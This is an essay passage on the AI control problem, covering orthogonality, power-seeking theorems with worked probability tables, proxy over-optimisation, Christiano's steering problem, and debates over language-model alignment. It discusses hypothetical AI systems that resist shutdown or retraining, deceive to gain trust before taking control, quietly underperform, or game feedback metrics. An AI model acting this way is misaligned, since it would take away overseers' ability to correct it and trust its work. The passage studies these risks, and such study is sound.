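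The reply has some force for a machine that takes its goals in ordinary words and acts on its best understanding of them, because understanding the words better would improve the goal. But training first has to give the machine the aim of following the best interpretation of what people told it. The reply has no force for Minsky's machine, which has a precise goal and understands it perfectly.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. It rules out the comforting idea that intelligence guarantees good aims, and it does so for any training method. It does not follow that every aim is equally likely. A language model gets much of its ability and many of its habits from the same human writing, so its abilities and its dispositions could go together in practice even though they can come apart in principle. (Some critics go further and argue that imitators lack dangerous aims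 altogether.)

A contributor to the discussion of *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that limiting a system's goals by design would not help much. The contributor pictures goals compatible with human life as a thin thread running through a vast space of possible goals. Any slight push during training would move the system off the thread, even if the design allowed pushes in only a few directions. To keep the system on the thread, the design would have to allow movement only along it.

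This is a neat argument if the thread is thin. The contributor accepts that it would fail if human values took up a large, fuzzy region in which small errors made little difference. People live with others whose values differ from their own in thousands of ways, which is some evidence that the region is reasonably large. But people have roughly equal power and depend on one another. It is harder to say whether someone with slightly wrong values would be safe with far more power than everyone else, and the geometry doesn't settle the question.

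### Why most aims favour staying on

The rubbish-collecting robot recharged only because it needed power to collect cans. A delivery robot or a robot that painted fences would have the same reason to recharge. Instrumental convergence extends this reasoning to machines that understand much more about their situation. Whether a machine's goal is to cure a disease or win at chess, it can usually do more towards that goal if it has resources and nobody switches it off.

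Carlsmith thinks AI differs from other hazardous technologies because a capable agent with the wrong objective could try to stop people from correcting it, and could outmatch them. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup.

The reasoning does not rely on rewards, but it does assume that the agent's aims concern the future state of the world. A system that wanted only to make its present answer accurate would gain very little from still running next year. This part of the argument would not apply to a training method that reliably produced such short-sighted aims, or to one that reliably gave an agent a strong enough preference for obeying a shutdown order.

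Turner and others have tried to express the intuition mathematically. A 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues covered only agents that choose perfectly, which no trained system does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed this condition, with a theorem that covers perfect maximisers, imperfect ones and some procedures that choose at random.

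Let θ be a parameter that determines how the machine makes decisions, such as the utilities it assigns to outcomes. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the machine brings about an outcome in the set X, given θ. Suppose A contains the outcomes in which the machine shuts down and B contains those in which it stays on. Swapping the utilities among the outcomes produces variants of θ, and the set of all these variants is the orbit of θ.

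The decision-maker is n-fold retargetable from A to B if there are n ways of swapping that each turn every variant favouring A into a variant favouring B, with no two of the swaps ever leading to the same variant. The swaps also have to produce settings that the decision-maker could actually have. Under these conditions, the theorem is:

(number of variants with p(B | θ) > p(A | θ)) ≥ n × (number of variants with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ))

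The proof is a counting argument. Each variant that favours shutdown corresponds to n variants that favour staying on, and no two shutdown variants share any of these. So at least n times as many variants favour staying on as favour shutdown.

Suppose, for example, that there are four possible outcomes. The machine shuts down in one of them, and in each of the other three it stays on and does something different. If one outcome has utility 1 and the rest have utility 0, there are four possible utility functions. A maximiser shuts down only if shutdown has utility 1, so it stays on under three of the four. Here n is 3, because the 1 can move from shutdown to any of the three other outcomes.

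A less reliable machine might choose each outcome with probability proportional to exp(utility). The favoured outcome gets a weight of about 2.718 and each of the other three gets 1, for a total of 5.718. If the machine favours shutdown, it still stays on with probability 3/5.718, or 0.52. If it favours one of the others, it stays on with probability 4.718/5.718, or 0.83. The table also includes a machine that ignores utility and picks an outcome at random.

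| Outcome with utility 1 | Maximiser stays on | Exponential chooser stays on | Random chooser stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Any one of the other three | 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Average over the four placements | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

All three averages are 0.75 because three of the four outcomes involve staying on, and any rule that treats the outcomes alike apart from their utilities will give that average. The tendency to stay on comes from the proportion of such outcomes, not from intelligence. A cleverer machine is better able to bring about the outcome it favours, even when people are trying to prevent it.

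The theorem also does not cover some decision-makers. Turner and Tadepalli describe one that picks the same outcome whatever its settings. If that outcome is shutdown, no swap of utilities will make it stay on. Such a system would be safe in this respect but useless. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that useful systems are generally retargetable, because people want to be able to direct a system to many different tasks.

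Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this idea with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. After 1,000 steps, the player can end up on many more screens if it leaves the first room than if it stays there. A procedure that picks the best final screen will therefore leave the room under most ways of assigning values to screens. An early RL system called DQN could not learn to leave the room under any of the rewards they consider, so changing the rewards would not redirect it. Go-Explore, a later method that explores much better, probably could be redirected. They infer that RL will become more retargetable as it improves, and that sufficiently advanced RL would tend to produce agents that seek power.

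The formal support for the claim that the control problem does not depend on the training method is limited. Turner and Tadepalli state their theorem without reference to any training method, but all their worked cases involve simple choice rules, planning or RL. They say only that the results might apply in some way to other kinds of machine learning.

For a model trained by imitation, the natural thing to vary would be the recorded behaviour. One could imagine shuffling human writing until the people in it treated death as routine. But developers train on one particular, unshuffled collection, and a theorem about most of its shuffled versions gives little information about that one.

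### What the counting leaves out

The same difficulty affects the theorem even where it clearly applies. Most ways of shuffling an agent's utilities might favour staying on, but developers don't choose utilities at random. They try to choose good ones, and they discard systems that behave badly. A claim about most possible aims therefore supports a claim about the aim a system will probably have only if we also assume that training doesn't favour safe aims.

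The result also depends on what counts as an outcome. If shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leads to three, staying on is favored three to one. But the world continues after someone switches off a machine, and a machine that has goals about the world could distinguish between many ways the world might continue. If shutdown also led to three outcomes, the tendency to stay on would disappear.

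A defender can answer that a machine that stays on keeps more of these possibilities open, because it can influence events and still shut itself down later. This is close to Turner and Tadepalli's idea of power-seeking, in which an agent moves to states from which it could do well at a wide range of goals. This answer is good in many situations, but the defender has to show for each one that staying on leaves more possibilities open.

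The game Turner and Tadepalli use shows how much depends on whether an agent values its immediate actions or where it ends up later. Suppose the player has five possible first actions and will die unless it chooses to climb down a ladder. If it assigned values directly to those actions, most assignments would get it killed, because only one of the five is climbing down. If it assigned values to where it ends up later, most assignments would favour climbing down and surviving. The theorem is correct in both cases, but it supports the worry about power only for agents that care about later consequences. Turner and Tadepalli accept that agents retargetable only over immediate actions seem less concerning.

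Philosophers have examined instrumental convergence without relying on this theorem. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what a rational agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were picked at random. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more options later. He doesn't find a similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list of useful means, such as acquiring resources and improving oneself. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

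Gallow's result counts against predictions of catastrophe more than against the control problem itself. An agent that tends to preserve its desires would make it harder for its builders to correct desires they had got wrong. But this is only a tendency, and the builders might be able to overcome it with other incentives or different training.

Christian Tarsney reaches a somewhat more favorable conclusion in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may not predict much. To predict that an agent will choose the option that gives it more power, one has to know which option that is, and this often depends on what the agent wants. Money gives more power to someone who wants to build a bridge, for example, but a reputation for honesty might give more to someone who wants to negotiate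 a peace. Tarsney adds that the prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would be useful for almost any goal.

A superintelligence that could get its way against all opposition falls under this exception, so instrumental convergence is a better guide to superintelligence than to the AI systems people can test today. Much of the support for this premise therefore comes from the premise about capability. Someone who doubts that a superintelligence could overpower everyone else should also be less confident that it would try.

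David Thorstad raises a different objection in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*. People fear that AI will take power away from humanity, but the theorems prove only that many agents would rather keep their options open. Pac-Man avoids a ghost to keep his options open, and nobody loses anything when he does. An argument for disempowerment must also assume that people and the agent want the same limited things, or that people will try to stop the agent. Both assumptions are plausible for a superintelligence with aims its builders dislike, but the theorems don't establish them.

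Svarc makes a related complaint in *Philosophy of AI* about Cappelen and colleagues, who had presented a short argument that AI will destroy humanity and examined how it might fail. According to Svarc, they never substantiated their claim that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with people. An AI could be powerful without being in conflict with people, so the argument in premises has to derive the conflict from the failure to give the system the right aims.

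### Turner's change of mind

Turner became a sharp critic of how people use the power-seeking theorems. In his thesis, he predicted that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also thought it about 70% likely that unaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with human interests) would wipe out humanity within fifty years. In a later essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he writes that he misdirected thousands of hours towards the theorems.

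He objects to the inference from a system's training reward to its goals, not to the proofs themselves. He argues that in modern RL, the reward controls how strongly each attempt changes the network. It need not become the network's goal, just as a person who learned to cook because of praise need not want praise above all else. If he is right, a theorem about agents that maximise various rewards may not describe any agent that training would produce.

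Turner and Tadepalli had already said they were speculating when they supposed that different rewards would train different internal goals into a capable system, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. Without this supposition, the theorem about choice is still true, but nothing supports applying it to trained systems.

The later essay also attacks counting arguments more generally. Most of the functions that fit a network's training data would give absurd results on new data. Trained networks usually do much better, because training does not pick at random from all the functions that fit. For the same reason, even if many bad aims are possible, it doesn't follow that training will probably find one. A reader replied that the best-known defenders of counting arguments don't claim to count functions this way. That is fair, but anyone who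 counts something else still has to show that training is likely to favour it.

Turner now sees no good evidence that future language models will be an existential danger without somebody directing them at a large-scale task. He still worries about people turning models into agents and giving them such tasks, about states misusing AI, and about powerful institutions handing their decisions over to it. His change of mind therefore weakens the case for one way that AI could develop dangerous aims, but does not rule out others.

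If the reward doesn't become the system's goal, then choosing a good reward doesn't guarantee a good goal, so builders would have to find out what their training had produced. Turner is much more optimistic than he used to be about what they would find, but that optimism needs evidence from trained systems, just as the earlier pessimism did.

### Aims that leave something out

Even if builders could make a system pursue exactly the objective they gave it, they would still have to choose the right objective. In practice they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in that usually leaves out part of what they want.

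*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies what happens when a powerful optimiser pursues an incomplete proxy for what people value. In its model, people care about several features of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. People want more of every feature, and all the features compete for limited resources. The optimiser can therefore raise its score by taking resources away from the features the proxy omits, and if it continues for long enough, it pushes them down to the lowest possible level. The paper works out when this makes people arbitrarily badly off overall.

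For example, suppose a hospital has 10 units of money to divide between treating patients and cleaning the wards. The real value of a division is ln(treatment) + ln(cleaning), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit spent on either one adds less value than the last. The proxy measures only treatment.

| Treatment | Cleaning | Proxy score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
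| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

At first the proxy is a good guide, because moving money from cleaning to treatment raises the real value too. After the even split, it no longer is. In the last step, the proxy score rises by about 0.01 while the real value falls by about 4.6. The hospital's measure was sensible, but the optimiser kept raising it past the point where doing so helped. Researchers have also measured this kind of over-optimisation in real systems.

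The result holds for anything that maximises the proxy, whether RL trained it or a programmer wrote a search that compares budgets. It therefore supports the independence claim better than the retargetability theorem does, at least across methods that optimise. It doesn't apply to a system that imitates a competent hospital manager, which isn't maximising treatment. An imitator could still cause the problem if somebody used it to suggest a thousand budgets and then picked the one with the highest score.

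The size of the loss also depends on the conditions. If a law required the hospital to spend at least 2 units on cleaning, the real value could not fall below 2.77, however much the system optimised its score. The loss would also be smaller if treatment and cleaning didn't draw on the same money, or if the system stopped at a score that was good enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by revising the proxy over time, as a hospital would if it noticed dirty wards and started measuring cleanliness.

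People normally deal with bad targets by revising them, and this works tolerably well. With a superintelligence, though, it works only if the system lets people revise its objective. If Gallow is right that agents tend to preserve their desires, a sufficiently capable system might resist the revision, or behave well until nobody could make one. The proxy result and instrumental convergence are therefore stronger together than either is alone, because the proxy result gives a reason to expect mistakes in the objective and instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect trouble in correcting them.

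### Setting aims by a method nobody has invented

There is reasonable support for the claim that no existing method can reliably give a system the intended aims. A programmer who writes an objective by hand can leave something out. A developer who uses RL can leave something out of the reward, and also can't be sure what the trained network will aim at. Recorded behaviour often doesn't show why people acted as they did, so a system trained to imitate it could copy their actions in familiar situations and do something unexpected in new ones. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* finds the problem unsolved in LeCun's design as well as in Silver and Sutton's.

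The independence claim, however, also covers methods that nobody has invented, and one of them might make aims easy to set. Its designers might be able to read a system's goals directly and edit them, in which case the control problem would arise but they would already have the answer. Arguments based on the difficulties with current methods cannot rule this out.

Defenders can show that the control problem is real without ruling out a good result, because an unknown training method comes with no guarantee of one. To show that a bad result is likely, they would also need some reason to think that the method will produce agents and that those agents' aims will be hard to set. The four premises give a general reason to look for trouble in any future method, but how likely the trouble is will depend on the method.

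### How much a general argument can tell anyone

Cameron Berg (2022), in *Question 2*, accepts that some risks could arise whatever learning architecture a general AI used. He adds that any description of these risks must be "low-resolution", because it has to fit every architecture and so can't include the details of any.

His main example is misalignment, which he divides into two kinds of failure. A system can achieve its goal in the wrong way. If asked to raise living standards in a poor country, it might make a few people extremely rich, which raises average income but helps hardly anyone else. A system can also do the right thing for the wrong reason. It might adopt excellent economic policies to gain trust that will later help it take control. These descriptions make sense for any system that pursues goals, but they would not help an engineer find the fault in a particular network.

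Berg suspects that the training method affects which of the two failures is more likely. He thinks that systems trained by supervised learning might be more likely to achieve goals in the wrong way, because labelled examples put few limits on the strategy the system learns. He expects RL systems to be more likely to have the wrong reasons, because he associates deception with the kind of complex internal values that RL can produce. He presents these as guesses, but he is more confident that a system that keeps learning after release will be harder to make safe, because its builders have to consider every system it could become.

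Berg considers misuse by people the risk closest to being independent of architecture. Somebody could ask a perfectly obedient AI to build a biological weapon, and it would hardly matter how the AI had learned to do it. But under Bostrom's definition of the control problem, an AI that obeys a malicious builder is a success, so this risk mostly lies outside the problem.

Berg thinks general descriptions have some use but are insufficient. Once researchers agree that a failure could occur in any architecture, they still have to work out what it would look like in each plausible one. He points out that even if RL and supervised learning both produced systems that sought power, the best way to prevent it might differ. For example, a safeguard that stops a reinforcement learner from tampering with its reward is no use in a system that learned entirely from recordings, and removing bad behaviour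 from the recordings doesn't help with a robot that learns by trying things out.

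## Making weak agents smarter and using smart agents safely

Most AI research tries to make machines better at learning, planning and predicting. Far fewer people have worked on how to use a machine that is already good at these things. Paul Christiano tried to state this second problem precisely in *The steering problem* (2014), which he abridged in 2018 as *The Steering Problem*. He imagines a programmer who can use human-level mental abilities as black boxes, feeding in questions and using the answers without looking inside. He asks whether this programmer could write a program "as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities".

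Berg complained that a general account of AI risk has to be vague because it must fit every architecture. Christiano avoids some of this vagueness by describing precisely what the boxes can do, without specifying what made them able to do it.

### What the problem asks

Christiano picks an imaginary person, Hugh, and calls a box Hugh-level if it does at least as well as Hugh at a precisely stated task. One such box is a question-answerer, which takes a statement and returns a probability. It is Hugh-level if its judgements are never predictably worse than his. Another is a function-learner, which sees a series of labelled examples and guesses the next label, and its guesses have to be at least as good as Hugh's on average. He also includes a reinforcement learner. Whatever it has observed so far, its expected reward from then on must be as high as Hugh's would be. (Hugh has a decent computer,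 so he can turn a camera's raw data into a picture before he judges it.)

Usefulness is harder to define. Let H be a box that behaves just like Hugh, either by simulating him or by sending questions to him at a remote desk. A program P is as useful as Hugh for a task X if people can efficiently convert every project that uses H for X into one that uses P instead. The new project must not take much more time, computing, human labour or other resources, or have significant extra side effects. Christiano informally calls P "as useful as Hugh" if it passes this test for the tasks people care about most.

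Suppose a journal uses fifty copies of H to answer authors' emails, then replaces them with fifty copies of P. P's replies are equally good, except that one in a hundred promises to publish a paper nobody has reviewed. If an editor has to read every reply before it goes out, P is less useful than Hugh, even if it knows the journal's rules better than he does. P's motives aren't part of the definition, but bad motives would usually cause extra labour or side effects.

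Christiano suggests that "well-motivated" could simply mean wanting the user's project to succeed. Alternatively, the requirement could be that the program match any human when its boxes are at that human's level. This version needs no definition of good motives, because the humans it must match include possible ones who are wholeheartedly devoted to the job. He also wants solutions to keep working far above the human level, where Hugh is no longer a benchmark. There, the system should work towards its owner's interests and be nearly as effective as the best goal-directed system anyone could build from the same abilities.

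The limiting case is a box with unlimited computation, which can run any algorithm in a single step. It could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, and it is in a sense Hugh-level at every task that someone can state precisely. But nobody can tell it to be useful, because nobody knows which algorithm to run. Christiano grants that an exact simulation of a helpful person would work, but he otherwise sees no clear way to solve the steering problem, even with this box. This is his best reason for treating steering as a separate problem.

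### Running a conference

Christiano's main example is a capable AI that has to run an academic conference. The programmer must decide how the AI will use its abilities to make decisions.

One option is to write down exactly what makes a conference good, including interesting talks, a sensible budget, vegetarian food, step-free access and a timetable in which related sessions don't clash. Christiano thinks a complete list would take too long to write, if anyone could write it at all. An incomplete list is risky with a strong planner because, like the optimiser that cut the hospital's cleaning budget, the planner has reason to save money on whatever the list leaves out. If the list didn't mention travel, the planner might book an excellent, cheap venue four hours from the nearest airport.

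The AI could instead imitate successful organisers. It would then never do better than they do, even if it were able to. Christiano expects it to do worse in practice, unless somebody also explains which features of their work matter and why. An organiser might choose a hotel because the owner will hold rooms without a deposit, and an imitator that looks for similar hotels could miss that reason. Predicting a person accurately also takes more skill than the person has. If Alice always does what she thinks Bob would do, she may do worse than if she had used her own judgement, however clever Bob is. Imitation might still be safer than the alternatives, even if it performs worse.

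The programmer could also tell the AI to maximise the attendees' satisfaction, but then, in Christiano's words, "we'll get what we measure". Suppose 300 people each spend ten minutes on a feedback form at the end. That takes 50 hours in total and mostly records how they felt on the last day, so the AI has a reason to spend the speakers' travel money on the closing dinner. An hour-long interview with each person would be more informative, but it would take 300 hours and still couldn't show whether the conference had started a collaboration that produced results two years later. An AI with enough freedom might also raise its score in ways unrelated to the conference, such as filling in the forms itself.

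People usually deal with all this by giving the job to someone who cares how the conference goes. That person will notice the problem with the airport without being told to look for it.

An alternative is to keep people in charge, for example by having the AI suggest three venues and a human organiser choose one. Christiano accepts this while AI systems remain limited, but he thinks it will stop working as they improve. A million people can't closely supervise a billion machines, engineers can't approve individual Google searches, and a physics undergraduate can't follow the reasoning of a team of world-class physicists. He expects organisations that need less human oversight to outcompete the rest unless people coordinate to prevent it.

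These objections are fairly weak for one conference, because the organiser has only a few large decisions to make and months to make them. His case for autonomy depends on a forecast that machines will make most decisions, including decisions about how to think, and that anyone who slows them down to check will fall behind competitors.

### Changing where the abilities come from

The difficulties with the conference don't depend on RL. Each of Christiano's boxes could help run it, but a person would still have to supply something the box doesn't contain.

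| Box | One way to use it | What a person still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answerer | Ask how likely each plan is to please attendees, and take the best | The question |
| Function-learner | Train it on organisers' past decisions, and follow its predictions | Whose decisions to copy |
| Reinforcement learner | Let it make the decisions, and reward it for high ratings | The reward |

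A new training method would make the boxes better or cheaper, but it wouldn't by itself fill in the last column. The steering problem would still make sense without any reinforcement learners, so it helps make the independence claim precise.

The problem may be much harder for some kinds of AI than for others, though. In a later review, *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano says he has a reasonable candidate solution for a question-answerer, but it is hard to test and relies on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations. For a predictor, he has a promising approach that people could test thoroughly, but the predictor would have to be very powerful. For a reinforcement learner or supervised learner, he has only a "superficially plausible" solution and little idea whether it would work. He thinks a solution for those learners would also work under almost any other reasonable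 assumption. He also says the whole problem looks much easier than he had expected.

This gives critics some support, because abandoning RL in favour of question-answerers could make the problem considerably easier if Christiano's ranking is right. Critics can also say that he made the problem independent of the training method by leaving the training method out. That is true, and it would be a serious flaw if abilities never came as black boxes like these.

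### Building agents and getting their help

Carlsmith similarly distinguishes building superintelligent agents, which he calls "creation", from gaining safe access to their main beneficial capabilities, which he calls "elicitation". Eliciting a capability means getting the performance the agent would give if it tried its hardest to do the task in the desired way. If a superhuman medical researcher quietly did mediocre work, its builders would have achieved creation but not elicitation.

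He uses the two terms to sort the outcomes in which people don't lose control:

| Outcome | Have people built superintelligent agents? | Can they safely elicit the main beneficial capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | The question doesn't arise |
| Handling it | Yes | No, perhaps only for a few tasks such as mathematics research |
| Solving it | Yes | Yes |

People are currently avoiding the problem. Carlsmith points out that they might be able to keep avoiding it and still get most of the benefits of superintelligence, for instance from systems that are not agents or that are superhuman in only a few subjects. If they can't, they may have to give up some benefits for safety, and he wants to keep that option open. If builders locked a superintelligence away and never used it, they would have solved the control problem by Bostrom's definition, but Carlsmith would say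 that they had only handled it.

Christiano's boxes can't hold anything back, because a box that gave worse answers than Hugh wouldn't be Hugh-level. Carlsmith's agents may have their own aims and may do less than their best, so his version is closer to what Loosemore and his opponents were arguing about. But Carlsmith doesn't require a solution to give the agent good motives. An agent might work hard because it wants to help, or because its surroundings leave it no better option. He also doesn't require values so perfect that people could safely let the agent run the world, or a method that would work for every later system. He would ask the first safe superintelligence for help with its successors.

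### Whether the two tasks come apart

Christiano considers the objection that working out what we want from machines may be inseparable from getting them to do it. Perhaps nobody will be able to say what a good automated organiser is until people have built a few bad ones. He replies that a clearer idea of what we want might also help us build it. Steering is then either a distinct problem that ordinary research won't solve along the way, or another way of looking at the same difficulties that is worth exploring in parallel. That is a decent reason to do the research, but it leaves open whether the tasks are separate.

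The objection is more serious when we consider motives, because the process that makes a system capable also affects what it tries to do. Treating the systems as black boxes ignores this connection.

Christiano partly concedes the point. He distinguishes human-level performance on whole tasks from human-level versions of the brain's low-level functions, such as perception and intuition, and thinks steering becomes harder as we move towards the second. It would be very hard to work out what a person wants by studying their brain. Some human goals are also far from anything evolution favoured, and a person whose task doesn't serve those goals may do something else. A machine made from similar parts could be just as unpredictable. In his stocktaking, his example is a reinforcement learner that decides at a key moment that it cares more about self-actualisation than reward. He says questions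 like this are more closely tied to the particular techniques used to build an AI.

This is a substantial concession to critics who think the training method matters. If the danger is a stray motive, it is a mistake to treat the system as a black box. A commenter on the abridged essay noticed that Christiano's later research was about how to train a system from the ground up, not how to use one that already exists. But the concession doesn't justify dismissing the control problem. If abilities and motives come from the same process, people who improve the abilities are also shaping the motives, whether or not they pay attention to them, so they would have to do the safety work earlier.

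The objection also has a hopeful version, which relies on training with human feedback, the kind of RL whose scores come from predicted human ratings. This training makes a language model both more obedient and more useful to customers. An optimist might conclude that the market will ensure AI can be steered, since nobody wants to pay for a product that ignores their instructions.

Carlsmith gives this some support in another essay in the same series, about whether AI motives will be too alien to be safe. He is impressed by how easily fairly basic techniques of this kind have produced good behaviour, and by how well it has carried over to situations somewhat unlike those in training. He also thinks developers have a commercial incentive to build systems that follow instructions safely, even on long projects.

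But training with human feedback is itself an attempt at steering, close to Christiano's option of maximising satisfaction. Pretraining supplied much of the ability, and developers then had to train the model further to make that ability useful. At that stage they could have rewarded flattery, or obedience to one political party, without first making the model less capable. The success of human feedback therefore shows that one procedure can improve obedience and usefulness together, but not that a more capable system will be more obedient by default. The market argument is also limited to what customers can notice, so a conference AI that always put on a superb closing dinner might sell very well.

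### Whether a clever machine would understand what we meant

Before his attack on RL, Loosemore wrote *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), which discusses a machine that has to maximise human happiness and puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical that he and others treat as a stand-in for pleasure. He argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be too clever to misunderstand its instructions this badly. In a related story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces and, once it is powerful enough, fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

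Bill Hibbard, whose writing had prompted Yudkowsky's story, replied that such an AI would have to be smart enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Loosemore agrees. If a person seriously proposed the drip as the way to make everyone happy, most of us would question their sanity.

Loosemore claims that the stories rely on what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, under which a machine that has reached a conclusion can never suspect its own reasoning. He argues that a superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts were blurry, that its probabilities contained errors and that it had to cut its searches short. It should therefore take its programmers seriously when they tell it that the drip was a design error. He isn't claiming that intelligence makes machines kind. A machine that knew it was fallible but acted as if it weren't would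 contain a contradiction, and Loosemore expects it to notice this and redesign itself to weigh a very large number of weak constraints at once. He calls the result a "swarm relaxation intelligence" and says that the world's roughly seven billion people are already working examples.

The standard reply is that a machine can know what its programmers want without caring, as with Minsky's machine. Loosemore's argument is convincing about beliefs. If the machine believes the drip is what its programmers intended, their protest is excellent evidence that it is wrong. But if its code defines happiness as a dopamine level, it could agree that they wrote the wrong definition without having made any mistake in its reasoning. It would also judge any new design by its present goal, so it might repair its reasoning and keep the definition. The seven billion working examples include con artists, who understand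 what other people want without caring about it.

Loosemore is more persuasive about what he calls checking code, which compares a machine's goals with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky likes the idea but worries that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before it acts would rewire anyone before checking. The two instructions are different, because a machine could follow "make the programmers satisfied" by terrible means, whereas "do nothing they haven't approved" forbids the rewiring.

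Carlsmith would similarly like an advanced AI to ask of each available action whether that action follows its instructions, much as an honest person asks whether a statement would be a lie. The AI wouldn't try to maximise how much it follows instructions over time, so it would obey an order to shut down even though it could then follow no further orders.

Builders would still have to build such a rule into the machine and make sure the machine keeps following it. Carlsmith worries about what safety researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. An AI that also pursues a long-term goal may find an equally harmful route that the rule doesn't quite cover. For example, an AI that refuses to lie might find a way to take power without lying. A commenter replying to Loosemore made the same point, writing that his disasters are only illustrations and that builders could probably guard against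 any one of them but can't expect to think of them all in advance. Loosemore answers that a good design would be careful in general, though he only outlines such a design.

If a system can understand the world without having good aims, it might also have no aims at all, which is a problem for some defenders. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which makes every intelligent system an agent by definition. Google Maps can predict a commute but can't drive the car. The criticism is fair, but even if a superhuman predictor had no aims, its owner could connect it to a program that chose whichever action had the highest predicted profit. Christiano thinks people could probably use human-level abilities in this way to design autonomous companies that were very good at growing.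 Such companies might pay people to protect them or campaign for changes in policy, and they could be hard to get rid of once they no longer served anybody.

### What language models changed

Both sides have had to adjust their arguments because of language models. These models are neural networks, which have more in common with Loosemore's preferred design than with the logical machines he attacked. They also learned to understand ordinary instructions very well long before anyone built a superintelligence.

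Matthew Barnett made the best-known case for optimism in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He distinguishes between an AI that merely understands what people value, one that gives people a function they can use to judge how good any outcome would be, and one that wants to bring about good outcomes. He accepts that Yudkowsky and his colleagues always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But he argues that they also expected such a function to be hard to get, and that GPT-4, then a leading model, had come close to providing it.

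Barnett takes his evidence from Yudkowsky's and Soares's own stories. In one by Yudkowsky, somebody wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a building, and a genie grants the wish without regard for whether she survives. Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones in cases like these about as well as an ordinary person. It also generally followed instructions as its users intended. Barnett argues that people should now think the whole problem is easier than they used to, but he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

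Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting a goal into its preferences, and that complicated goals make this even harder. Another participant pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it makes AI safe. Others objected that a stranger on the phone lacks context and is slower and less clever than the AI, while a language model inside the system could share everything the system knows.

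Barnett's function would be useful for planning the conference. The organisers could describe what they wanted in a paragraph, and the model would probably take the airport into account. The function would be less useful if a planner then searched for the plan with the highest score. Among a million plans, the top-scoring plan may well be one that the model overrates, even if the model judges most plans as well as a person would. People also approve bad plans when a clever enough salesman designs them to appeal. Judgement that is good enough for ordinary cases may therefore be a poor target for a powerful optimiser.

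Some participants doubted that the distinction between predicting human preferences and having them means much for current models. They asked how anyone could know that a model is only predicting if it does what people want across a huge range of tasks. That is a reasonable challenge, because "it knows but doesn't care" could otherwise explain away any amount of good behaviour. One participant accepted that current models do care about our preferences, but thought the important question was whether a powerful system would care robustly. It would have to care about nothing else that conflicted with those preferences, apply them correctly in new situations and keep doing so under much stronger optimisation. This is a better version of the reply, since researchers can test at least parts of it on current systems. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected such good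 language ability so early, and that this had changed some of their models of AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why helpful chatbots shouldn't give us hope, he began with human evolution. Their institute had used the same comparison in its 2017 research agenda. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because sex leads to reproduction, but people who understand this don't adopt natural selection's "goal" and decide that contraception is wrong.

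Carlsmith thinks the comparison with evolution leaves out an important difference in when concepts are learned. Humans had no concept of reproductive fitness until recently, so evolution couldn't have made them value it as such. A language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in its training, before developers shape its behaviour. It could still know the concepts without being motivated by them, but he thinks learning them early makes them more likely to become part of its motives. He also complains that people worried about AI often count a chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy.

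Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, have a similar complaint about the book. With that title, they write, one would expect it to be full of evidence, and they say that it isn't. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, an AI company, and open it by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. (Carlsmith, for his part, mentions that he was about to take a job at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.)

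Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that current models' motives would look very strange if we understood them. He doesn't think this dooms us, because a system that only has to follow instructions safely can have odd motives and still be reliable enough, much as an image classifier can be useful despite making mistakes no person would make. He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to turn down power.

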